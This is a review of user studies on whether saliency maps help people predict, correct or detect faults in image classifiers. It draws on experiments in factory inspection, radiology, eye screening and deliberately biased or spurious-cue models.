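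In the second experiment, nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from photographs in which the object resembled what the model mistook it for. Accuracy on these was 66% with maps and 84% without. A person without maps can assume that the model confuses the same things as people do and pick the option that most resembles the object, which is easy when the alternatives are random. Maps that black out much of the picture may have drawn attention away from the overall resemblance. When the model seemed to have used only part of an object, accuracy was slightly but not significantly higher with maps (57%) than without (52%).

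This result is compatible with Yang and colleagues' findings. Their participants had only two options, so anyone who suspected a mistake also knew the model's answer. Shen and Huang's participants knew the model had made a mistake and had to infer which one, so their task better tested whether a map conveys what the model detected.

### Learning a model's habits

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) used a model that answers questions about photographs. Each of the 280 participants saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 photographs. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. For some participants, the first 50 photographs were practice, with feedback after every prediction.

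Feedback raised participants' accuracy on the last 50 photographs from 62.7% to about 76% when predicting whether the model would be right, and from 21.3% to 51.1% when predicting its exact answer. They learned, for example, that the model usually answered "no" to the question about rain whatever the picture showed, and that it counted people badly.

Neither Grad-CAM maps nor maps of the model's internal attention made a significant difference, whether or not people also received feedback. The study split its participants among two tasks and many conditions, so it could have missed a modest effect. But the lack of a clear benefit makes sense, because these habits show up across many pictures, and a map of one street scene cannot show that the model would also have answered "no" for the next fifty.

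The maps did contain some information about failures. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted with 73% accuracy whether the model would be right, compared with 65% when it was given features of the photograph instead of the map. But the network had thousands of examples to learn from, while people had at most 50. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the maps that were not there.

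### Expecting errors and ignoring advice

None of these results shows that people with maps would give a prediction less weight once they saw it. Someone who expects a model to be wrong on a third of X-rays should still rely on it heavily if she is wrong on half of them herself. Someone who expects few mistakes can still reject the label "flagpole" when she sees it next to a picture of a barn. Yang and colleagues' participants did not see the model's answer before responding, so they had no chance to discount it.

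To connect how well people predict a model with how much they rely on it, a study has to measure both in the same people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their experiments on apartment prices, which did not use saliency maps. For each apartment, participants guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed it no more closely than others followed a complex model whose workings were hidden. Being able to predict the model thus did not lead them to rely on it more, although it was more accurate than they were. However, this comparison is between groups, and it concerns how accurately people predicted the model, not how many mistakes they expected it to make.

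The nearest equivalent with maps is a small study, *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021). Seven radiology residents and a medical student used maps and examples to predict whether a network would diagnose a collapsed lung on X-rays. They were right on six of eight X-rays on average. This may be weak evidence that they understood the network, because the maps showed its pixel-by-pixel estimate of whether a collapsed lung was present, so a bright map nearly revealed the answer.

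On other X-rays, the same eight people saw the network's diagnosis and decided whether to certify the network for similar images. This is closer to deciding whether a model is fit for use than to taking its advice. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. In 16 of those 25, one reason they gave was that they agreed with the diagnosis, so they were still judging the network by their own reading of the X-ray. Everyone saw maps throughout, so the study cannot show whether maps changed how many mistakes these doctors expected or how readily they certified the network, or whether either of these affected the other.

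## Clinicians and factory inspectors working with heatmaps

Radiologists and factory inspectors know what a tumour or a missing component looks like, so they can check whether the area a saliency map highlights shows one. Lay people who judge dog breeds or guess a network's answers have little such expertise. If maps help people decide when to correct a model, they should help radiologists and inspectors most.

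### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested this in two randomized experiments. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing or wrong component. With each board, the workers saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and the model's score, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). They knew that a score below 90 meant a defect was more likely and that the model could be wrong, but not how often it was wrong. Some workers also saw a heatmap marking where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

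In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States decided whether chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, an abnormal spot that may be cancer. Seven of the 50 X-rays did. The radiologists saw the same kind of score, again with or without a heatmap.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defective items that people caught and the share of faultless items that they passed. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because a worker who approved every board without looking would score 86%, compared with 50% on balanced accuracy. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% among the workers (95% confidence interval for the gain, 3.3 to 12.0 points) and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3 points).

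The published rates imply that each model was wrong on only five images, with three false alarms and two misses (defects on the circuit boards, lesions on the X-rays). These counts and the rates at which people overruled the model together give the average number of corrections per person.

| Average per person | Workers, score only | Workers, score and map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and map |
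|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions overruled | 12.7 of 195 (6.5%) | 2.7 of 195 (1.4%) | 12.4 of 45 (27.6%) | 8.1 of 45 (17.9%) |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 4.3 of 5 (86.4%) | 4.8 of 5 (96.9%) | 2.9 of 5 (57.7%) | 2.5 of 5 (50.8%) |
| All corrections | 17.0 | 7.6 | 15.3 | 10.6 |
| Final errors | 13.4 | 2.9 | 14.5 | 10.5 |

People with maps corrected the model less, like the dermatologists in Furby and colleagues' study. The workers made fewer than half as many corrections and the radiologists about 30% fewer. This was an improvement in both experiments, because at least three quarters of the corrections people made without maps replaced a right prediction with a wrong answer.

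Senoner and colleagues attribute the better performance to people following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones more often. The factory inspectors with heatmaps did both. The radiologists with heatmaps also followed correct predictions more often, but overruled slightly fewer wrong ones. That last difference may be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the published percentages gives a p-value of about 0.1.

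The two groups therefore seem to have improved for different reasons. Without maps, workers overruled wrong predictions 80 percentage points more often than right ones. With maps, the gap grew to 95 points, so they became much better at telling the two apart. Among the radiologists, the gap barely changed, from 30 points to 33. They mostly agreed with the model more, which helped because the model was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays.

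How far this would carry over to a worse model is a matter of arithmetic. Per 100 predictions of each kind, the map saved the radiologists 9.7 errors when the model was right and cost them 6.9 when it was wrong. With an error rate of e, the number of errors that maps save per 100 X-rays is

9.7 × (1 − e) − 6.9 × e

If radiologists reacted to every model's maps in the same way, the maps would reduce errors until the model was wrong about 58% of the time, so they would help with any reasonable model. But this calculation treats all errors as equal, and a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary scan. In this experiment, radiologists found 90.4% of lesions both with and without maps. The whole gain came from healthy X-rays. Radiologists without maps wrongly reported a lesion on about 32% of them, compared with about 23% for those with maps.

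Factory workers without maps made more errors (13.4) than they would have made by following the model blindly (5), and workers with maps made fewer (2.9). Radiologists made more errors than their model, with or without maps. However, that model found only 71.4% of the lesions, so the radiologists accepted many false alarms in exchange for missing fewer cancers. Senoner and colleagues point out that this caution is reasonable.

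The factory result is the strongest evidence that maps can help people catch a model's mistakes, but everyone judged the same five boards that the model got wrong, and a different set of mistakes might have been harder to spot. The percentages fit a split of 26 workers with maps and 22 without, in which case the workers with maps left 4 of 130 wrong predictions uncorrected and those without left 15 of 110. The workers without maps also had little information. A worker who sees a score of 84 and finds nothing wrong with the board may well decide that the model is oversensitive, and a plain label such as "defective" might have persuaded some workers to look again.

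### Why a small target suits a map

A heatmap can help someone find a defect even if they learn nothing about the model from it. On a circuit board, it acts as a cue, like the arrow or flash that psychologists use in classic attention experiments to suggest where on a screen a target will appear. In those experiments, people respond faster when the target appears at the cued place and slower when it appears elsewhere.

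An invented example shows how much a cue can matter when there are many places to look. Suppose that a board has 50 components, one of which is defective, and that an inspector has time to check 40 of them. Without a map, she checks the defective one 80% of the time. With a map that marks it, she can check it first and will nearly always find it. A cue can also prevent false alarms. If a faultless component looks wrong to her with probability f, the probability that at least one of n faultless components looks wrong is

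1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For f = 0.2% and n = 40, this is 7.7%. If she checks only the place that the map marks, it falls to 0.2%, but she will miss any defect the map does not mark. A sensible inspector would therefore start with the marked place and then check the rest.

The factory results mostly fit this account. Workers found 82% of the defects without maps and 93% with them. The model's score flagged 93% of the defects, so workers without maps must have approved some boards that the model had correctly flagged, presumably because they couldn't find the defect.

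Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers who had no experience of inspecting circuit boards. Maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and their detection of defects by 11.3 points, compared with 7.7 and 11.0 points for the factory workers. If the factory workers had benefited mainly by checking the model's reasoning against their own knowledge, the novices should have gained much less. Both groups could see that a component was missing once they knew where to look.

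The workers' speed fits less well with the idea that the map acts as a cue, because a cue normally makes people faster and they took about five seconds per board with or without maps. They may have used the time they saved to study the marked area, which would also explain why they caught more of the model's false alarms. A worker who looks at the red patch and finds a speck of dust knows why the score was low and can ignore the score.

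A heatmap would be far less useful on a photograph of a mole than it was on the circuit boards, where locating the defect was most of the task. The mole is usually in the middle of the picture, so the doctor already knows where to look and needs help deciding what it is. The dermatologists in Furby and colleagues' study were in this position, as were the lay people who judged dog breeds.

The radiologists with maps found no more lung lesions than those without, although lung lesions are small and easy to overlook and so should suit maps nearly as well. Those with the score alone found 90% of the lesions, and perhaps the low score was enough to make them search harder. Cueing therefore explains the factory result much better than it explains the radiologists' result.

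Results vary widely across other studies of doctors who search scans, and the larger gains come from weaker designs. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about a quarter less time. But they had already seen every image by the second reading, and no radiologist read the images twice without maps, so familiarity may account for part of both gains.

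*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study that measured the effect of a saliency map separately from that of the model's prediction. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with the prediction, and then with the map as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not significant. Because the maps came last, any practice effect would have favoured them here too.

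### Eyes with and without disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Some of its signs are tiny, such as microaneurysms (small bulges in the walls of blood vessels), so a doctor who grades a photograph of a retina also has to search for small targets. But many of the eyes examined in screening show no signs of the disease.

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form. They graded some photographs unaided, some with the model's scores for the five grades, and some with both the scores and a heatmap made with integrated gradients.

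The maps helped when the eye was diseased. An earlier summary of the study by Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), which covers nine of the doctors, reports that they chose exactly the right grade for such eyes 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with the model's scores, and 61.5% with the scores and a map. The model alone was right 57.5% of the time, about as often as doctors who saw only its scores. Doctors who also saw maps did somewhat better, though the margins of error, about 5.5 points, overlap.

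Sayres and colleagues found, however, that doctors who saw the maps graded eyes without the disease less accurately, because they reported disease that was not there. Integrated gradients may contribute to this error. Even when the attributions for an image add up to nearly zero, some spots will have larger values than others. If the software colours the largest values brightly, a healthy retina also gets bright spots, and a doctor who takes a bright spot as a cue may find a faint mark there and call it a microaneurysm.

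Because most people in a screening programme are healthy, a small loss of accuracy on healthy eyes can cancel a larger gain on diseased ones. If one eye in five has the disease, a gain of 4.6 points on diseased eyes, from 56.9% to 61.5%, adds 0.9 points to overall accuracy. A loss of 1.15 points on healthy eyes would cancel that gain.

The maps had an even smaller effect on referrals. Doctors usually aim to refer every eye with at least moderate disease. According to Ophthalmology 360, a trade publication, they identified 79% of these eyes unaided, 88% with the model's scores and 89% with scores and maps, while the share of other eyes that they cleared stayed high throughout. Taly and colleagues report that for most cases the map added nothing to the scores. It did help with poor photographs, with diseased eyes for which the model's prediction was uncertain, and with severe cases whose signs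 doctors often overlook. One such sign is scarring from earlier laser treatment, another target that is easy to recognize once someone has pointed to it.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes two cases that suggest why the model's scores were so useful without a heatmap. In one, two of three unaided doctors missed severe disease, and all three doctors who saw only the scores caught it. In the other, two of three unaided doctors saw no disease in an eye with moderate disease. The model also scored "no disease" highest, but it gave some weight to "moderate", and all three doctors who saw only the scores chose the correct grade. The spread of the five scores showed them that the prediction was uncertain, which a single label with a heatmap would not have done.

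Assistance also made the doctors slower and more confident. Their reading times fell during the study, most of all with maps, so they seem to have still been learning to use the maps. After months of practice, their results might be better, or they might raise fewer false alarms.

### A model that judged age instead of pneumonia

In the factory and in the eye study, the models were mostly right and their mistakes were scattered, whereas a biased model repeats the same mistake. Regulators have hoped that explanations would protect patients from biased models, since a doctor who sees that a prediction rests on irrelevant evidence can reject it.

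Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomized trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital clinicians (physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) from 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, each clinician read nine online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases had no model predictions, to provide a baseline. The next six came with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The predictions came with heatmaps for 226 of the clinicians and without them for the other 231.

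Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article about the trial, describes an example. The researchers had trained the model to estimate age from the X-ray and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmap marked the bones, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

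| Change from the baseline accuracy of 73% | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions hurt far more than the sound ones helped, and the heatmaps undid only about a fifth of the harm. Even that may overstate their value. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that the improvement with the biased model was not significant. The heatmaps also came with a 1.5-point gain when the model was sound. If they had a similar general benefit in both cases, perhaps because they made clinicians look at the X-ray more carefully, only about 0.7 points of the improvement with the biased model would be due to recognizing the bias.

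Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps were meant to be obvious and were completely focused on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. She and her colleagues had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model. Elsewhere she said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. A clinician who sees red on the collarbone has to realize that the model used the collarbone instead of the lungs, and that its number is therefore no guide to whether the patient has an infection. Many hospital clinicians have not been trained to read such maps, and they may have taken the red area as a technical quirk.

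The biased predictions were also easy to believe. Pneumonia is common in old people, so a high probability for an 84-year-old looks sensible. A clinician who accepts it counts the patient's age twice, once when she reads the case and again when she reads the prediction. Her agreement with the model then seems to confirm that the model is right. The biased predictions mainly reduced specificity (the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judged not to have it), which fits this explanation.

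A heatmap also cannot supply the correct diagnosis once a clinician has rejected the model's, so at best she returns to her own accuracy of 73%. In the factory, a worker could look at the marked spot and see for herself whether there was a defect. A red patch on a collarbone contains no evidence for or against the diagnosis, so the clinician can only take it as a reason to start again.

Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier trial, evidently this one, in which explanations improved accuracy by 1.5 points. They suggest that the biased maps may have lowered clinicians' trust in the sound model too, which would be a form of discounting. This is possible, but clinicians who saw maps kept following the biased model, even though its maps gave them the best reason to stop, and they were at least as accurate with the sound model as clinicians who saw no maps.

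### Doubting a model because of its map

Some specialists say that poor maps make them distrust a model. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) built a network that recognizes a group of muscle diseases on MRI scans and classifies about 95% of images correctly. They showed seven radiologists five of its saliency maps. The radiologists complained that red areas extended beyond the muscles, left out diseased tissue or lacked the symmetry they expected, and one called a map "very broad and generic". None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and two said they tended to distrust it.

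The complaints about the maps were fair. On average, only 30% of a map's intensity fell inside the area that a senior radiologist had outlined as diseased. The best map reached 80% and the worst 6%. The maps' faithfulness was also doubtful, because blurring the areas they marked most strongly changed the network's output barely more than blurring the areas they marked least.

But the model is right 95% of the time, so if the radiologists had acted on their stated distrust, they would have discounted its predictions too much. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues did not measure whether they would have done so. The radiologists reported their attitude after seeing five pictures and never had to make a diagnosis with the model's help. Other specialists have been less hostile. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, 26 medical experts found the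 maps reasonably relevant but were neutral on whether the maps increased their trust in the AI.

One case in a reader study of breast ultrasound comes closer to showing discounting in an actual decision. In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists judge 300 cases twice, at least two weeks apart. They first worked alone. The second time, they described the lesion in standard terms and then saw the model's probability of cancer, its three most likely risk grades and a heatmap.

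In this case, the model correctly called a lesion malignant. Seven of the eight radiologists thought its map marked the wrong region, and seven kept their original, wrong diagnosis of benign. One senior radiologist changed to malignant. If the radiologists rejected the prediction because of the map, a bad map led them to miss a cancer.

Zhong and colleagues chose this single case to illustrate errors, and the three cases they present beside it complicate its interpretation.

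| Model's diagnosis | Readers who thought the map was in the wrong place | Readers who kept a diagnosis that contradicted the model |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant (right) | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Malignant (wrong) | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Benign (wrong) | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Benign (right) | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

In the second case, the same kind of distrust was correct. Six radiologists thought the map was misplaced, and six rightly refused to call a benign lesion malignant. In the last two cases, every radiologist thought the map marked a relevant region, but most still kept their own diagnosis. In the fourth case, five of them continued to call a benign lesion malignant although the model was right. Radiologists who disagree with a model may thus keep their first reading whatever the map looks like, and some may criticize the map because they already disagree with the prediction.

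The results for all 300 cases also show radiologists holding back. The published rates imply that 156 of the lesions were malignant. On average, a radiologist found 106 of them alone and 115 with help, while the model alone found 132. So even with help, an average radiologist missed at least 17 cancers that the model had called malignant. (The figure is approximate, because each radiologist entered their own description of the lesion and this could change the model's output slightly.)

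Whether this amounts to discounting depends on how one weighs missed cancers against false alarms. The model also called 42 of the 144 benign lesions malignant, whereas the radiologists did so for about 24, with or without help. They therefore found more cancers with the model's help without raising more false alarms. Their overall accuracy with help was 78.6%, against 78.0% for the model, so following every prediction would not have made them more accurate, although it would have been better for the patients with those 17 cancers.

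Zhong and colleagues believe that the maps helped the radiologists choose which predictions to follow. They write that all changes in risk grade occurred in cases where the radiologists considered the map well placed, although in an appendix caption they write only that few occurred elsewhere. The radiologists judged that the map covered more than half of the lesion in over 70% of cases, so most changes would have fallen in that group even if the radiologists had ignored the maps. The model may also have been right more often when its map covered the lesion, which would give radiologists good reason to change their minds in those cases even without the map.

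The captions in the appendix describe four apparent counterexamples, in which every radiologist thought the map was in the wrong place but several still switched to the model's correct diagnosis. In three of these cases, some radiologists also changed their risk grade, which contradicts the main text. The researchers may have written "wrong" in the captions where they meant "right". If the captions are accurate, radiologists sometimes follow a prediction even when they reject its map, much as the clinicians did with the X-rays of elderly patients.

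There was no third group of readings with the model's prediction but no heatmap, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour was due to the maps. The improvement in finding cancers could have come entirely from the probability and the risk grades, as most of the improvement did in the eye study. The seven radiologists who left the cancer undiagnosed might have done the same without the map.

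## Judging from maps whether a model is faulty

The radiologists who distrusted a muscle-disease model after seeing five of its maps were judging the model as a whole. Developers and buyers do the same when they decide whether to put a model into use. Test accuracy may mislead them if the model has learned a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with it, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. A model that relies on the tag does well on test images from the same hospital but may fail at another. If a map marked the tag, a developer could spot the problem before release.

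### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known evidence that explanations can expose such a cue comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The explanations came from LIME, a method that hides random patches of a photograph, measures how the prediction changes and displays the patches that mattered most.

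Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight of the predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. After the students saw the same photographs with explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

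This is a large change, but no group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Being asked the same questions again may have made the students suspect that something was wrong, and even without the explanations, the model's two mistakes were evidence that it relied on the snow.

Colin and colleagues repeated this test with a proper control group in their prediction experiment with huskies and wolves. After only five examples, people with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 77.6% of the classifier's answers, compared with 55.7% for people who had seen examples without maps. Two other methods also helped significantly: occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did not. But plain gradients were among the most helpful maps for learning how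 a network distinguished two families of leaves, so a developer can't easily know in advance which method to use.

The participants were lay people who were not told about the role of the background, so people can discover a spurious cue on their own. But this cue was easy to spot, because snow or grass fills much of a photograph and is obviously not part of the animal. The clinicians who saw bones highlighted on a chest X-ray had a harder task, because they had to realize that bones reveal a patient's age.

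### Four faults in a dog classifier

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, compared several kinds of fault. They asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, then indicated on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale, and gave a reason.

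One model was sound. The researchers trained a second on photographs in which each dog breed always had the same background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees, and a third on randomly assigned labels. In a fourth, they replaced the last layer's weights with random ones. They also tested the sound model on breeds it had not been trained on.

Testers rejected the model with random labels, the model with random weights and the model facing unknown breeds, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Someone who recognizes a pug can tell without a saliency map that the label "Saint Bernard" is wrong.

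The model that had learned the backgrounds was harder to recognize as faulty. Testers saw dogs on the matching backgrounds, where such a model should usually predict the right breed. Their average ratings depended heavily on the type of map.

| Type of map | Sound model | Model that learned backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

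Most testers complained that the maps, whatever their type, did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. But testers who saw integrated gradients rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one. With the other two types of map, testers rated the faulty model much lower, though some still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore describe the testers as uncertain. Every tester saw maps, so the study cannot show how much the maps affected the ratings. The artificial backgrounds may have looked suspicious even without maps.

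A separate test without users suggests why maps are little help with wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues switched 10% of the labels in a set of bird and dog photographs, then compared the resulting model's maps for these photographs with those from a model trained on the correct labels. The maps looked alike, with similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. A network that has learned to call a particular dog a bird may still be responding to the dog, and the map shows that region but not its faulty connection to the label.

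*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result with neural networks in place of human testers. The model's predictions alone were enough to detect the label errors, but networks that received photographs and saliency maps were right only 50% to 65% of the time. Maps can also fail to reveal random weights, since some methods produce nearly the same map after a model's upper layers are randomized.

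A saliency map can expose a fault only if the fault changes which part of the image influences the prediction. For example, a map can reveal that a model has learned the background instead of the dog, but it may not reveal that a model has learned the wrong name for the dog, because that model may still rely on the dog.

### A cue that nobody has mentioned

In a second study, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether a warning about possible spurious cues makes a difference. To confirm that a faulty model really relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that did not contain it and calculated

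spurious score = P(model predicts the cue's class after the cue is added, given that it did not before)

Suppose a model assigns 200 X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty", and 180 of them switch to "pre-puberty" once a program stamps a hospital tag on them. The model's score is then 180/200, or 0.9. The researchers counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

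They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Only some of them received the warning. Participants saw the predictions with a SmoothGrad map, a concept test, a ranking of training photographs or no explanation. The concept test measures how strongly a concept such as "stripes" affects a class, and the ranking shows which training photographs most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings, again from 1 to 5.

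| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training photographs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people to reject the faulty model without a warning, because their median rating of it never fell below the middle of the scale. Even with a warning, only people who saw the concept test rejected the model.

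People who saw only predictions did not rate the faulty model below the sound one, whereas people who also saw saliency maps gave it a median rating one point lower than the sound model's on a five-point scale, with or without a warning. The faulty model's median rating was also one point lower with maps than without them, but this difference was significant only among people who had received no warning. Maps seem to have made people hesitate without convincing them that the model was bad. Hesitation might be enough for a company that releases only models rated 4 or higher, but medians on this scale are too coarse to show how many faulty models that hesitation would stop.

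In the technical part of the study, the researchers measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marks only the hospital tag. On hand X-rays with the tag, the average similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for faulty models, depending on the method, and 0.46 to 0.61 for sound models, which did not rely on the tag. On dog photographs, the range for sound models (0.73 to 0.81) fell within the range for faulty ones (0.71 to 0.88). A user who sees a bright tag therefore can't be sure that the model relies on it.

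When the cue was a blurred background, the maps barely highlighted it, with similarities of only 0.13 to 0.21 on the hand X-rays. Even a perfect map would have shown only that the background mattered, so the user would still have had to guess that the model was responding to its sharpness.

A map also cannot mark a cue that is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognize sheep by an artificial patch in the training photographs. It often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM map of such a mistake could not reveal the cause, because the photograph contained no patch. Someone who searched for faults by looking only at maps of the model's errors would have missed this one.

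The rarer the cue, the more maps a user has to inspect. If 2% of X-rays have a tag, a random sample of 20 has a 33% chance of including at least one tagged image, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to choose images that contain the suspected cue and to compute the map for the class that the cue predicts. This is good advice, but only users who already suspect a particular cue can follow it.

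Some user studies tell participants what to be suspicious of. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) used models that explain their answers with visual or verbal concepts. The instructions described the wolves in snow and told participants to mark visual concepts that did not focus on the right object, so participants already knew what kind of location to distrust.

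*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Its evidence is a computed score that compares explanations of models with and without the fault, but a buyer usually has no fault-free version of the model to compare.

### Picture or caption

Even a question about location can be hard to answer from a map. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, using photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption written at the bottom. They trained several networks, including one on captions that always named the object and one on captions that were always random words. The networks could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

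The researchers removed the captions and measured each network's accuracy again to find out whether it had used the picture or the caption. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network relied mainly on the picture, and if it fell, they concluded that the caption had mattered. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture than on the caption.

Fifty online workers then judged one of these two networks from its maps. They saw four photographs with maps for each type of object and each of two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. Whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

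The researchers acknowledge that the ground truth is only approximate. Suppose a network adds 1 point for a cab in the picture and 3 points for the word "cab", and predicts "cab" whenever the total is at least 1. It would still always be right without captions, even though the caption contributes three quarters of the score when it is there. Workers thought the caption mattered more for cabs in the network trained with correct captions, and testing without captions does not fully prove them wrong. Swapping in false captions would have been more decisive. The other network is a clearer case because it was trained with random captions, which could not have helped it learn. Even for that network, workers saw no significant difference in importance between the picture and the caption for cabs.

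Part of the problem may be that it is hard to compare a small region with a large one by eye. Suppose a caption covers 5% of the pixels and is four times as bright on the map as the picture, which covers the rest. The caption's total is 5 × 4 = 20 and the picture's is 95 × 1 = 95, so the picture accounts for 83% of the importance. Many people would still point to the caption. With the wolves, a user only had to notice that the background mattered, not work out whether it mattered more than the animal.

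Two newer user studies also examine how people read maps, but not whether they can use them to detect a faulty model. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people saw heatmaps of photographs with at least two objects and named the class the model was focusing on. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether a map gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. Its maps came from networks trained in three different ways, none deliberately faulty, so higher trust in one type of map would not show that people could use it to reject a bad model.

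### Choosing between two models

Developers often have to choose between models. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave this task to 43 people with some machine-learning experience and excluded one who had misunderstood it. One model detected buses and trains. The researchers had trained the other on wrong labels, using photographs of cars, vans and trucks as positive examples, so it actually detected cars.

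Participants studied 32 photographs with both models' answers and confidence scores. They then answered 15 questions about which model to deploy in a given situation or which was more likely to be right about a new photograph. Some saw maps only with the 32 examples, and others saw them with the questions too. The researchers drew one type of map, the oracle, by simple rules rather than from the networks, so that the difference between the two models' maps would always indicate the right choice.

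| Map | Accuracy, maps with examples only | Accuracy, maps with examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without maps were right 67.8% of the time, and no group differed significantly from them after correction for multiple comparisons. With only about six people in each group, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. The published margins of error, roughly 10 percentage points, seem to treat all the answers in a group as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The study does show that people can fail to use a map that reveals the answer, since even the oracle group that saw maps on every question got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

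The participants' descriptions of the models are more informative. Judging by the published percentages, five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned the false detections of cars, compared with one of the six without maps and three of the 24 with real maps. The oracle maps seem to have helped some people identify the fault, but the people who saw them did not make significantly better choices. Some of the others noticed the problem with cars but did not realize how important it was.

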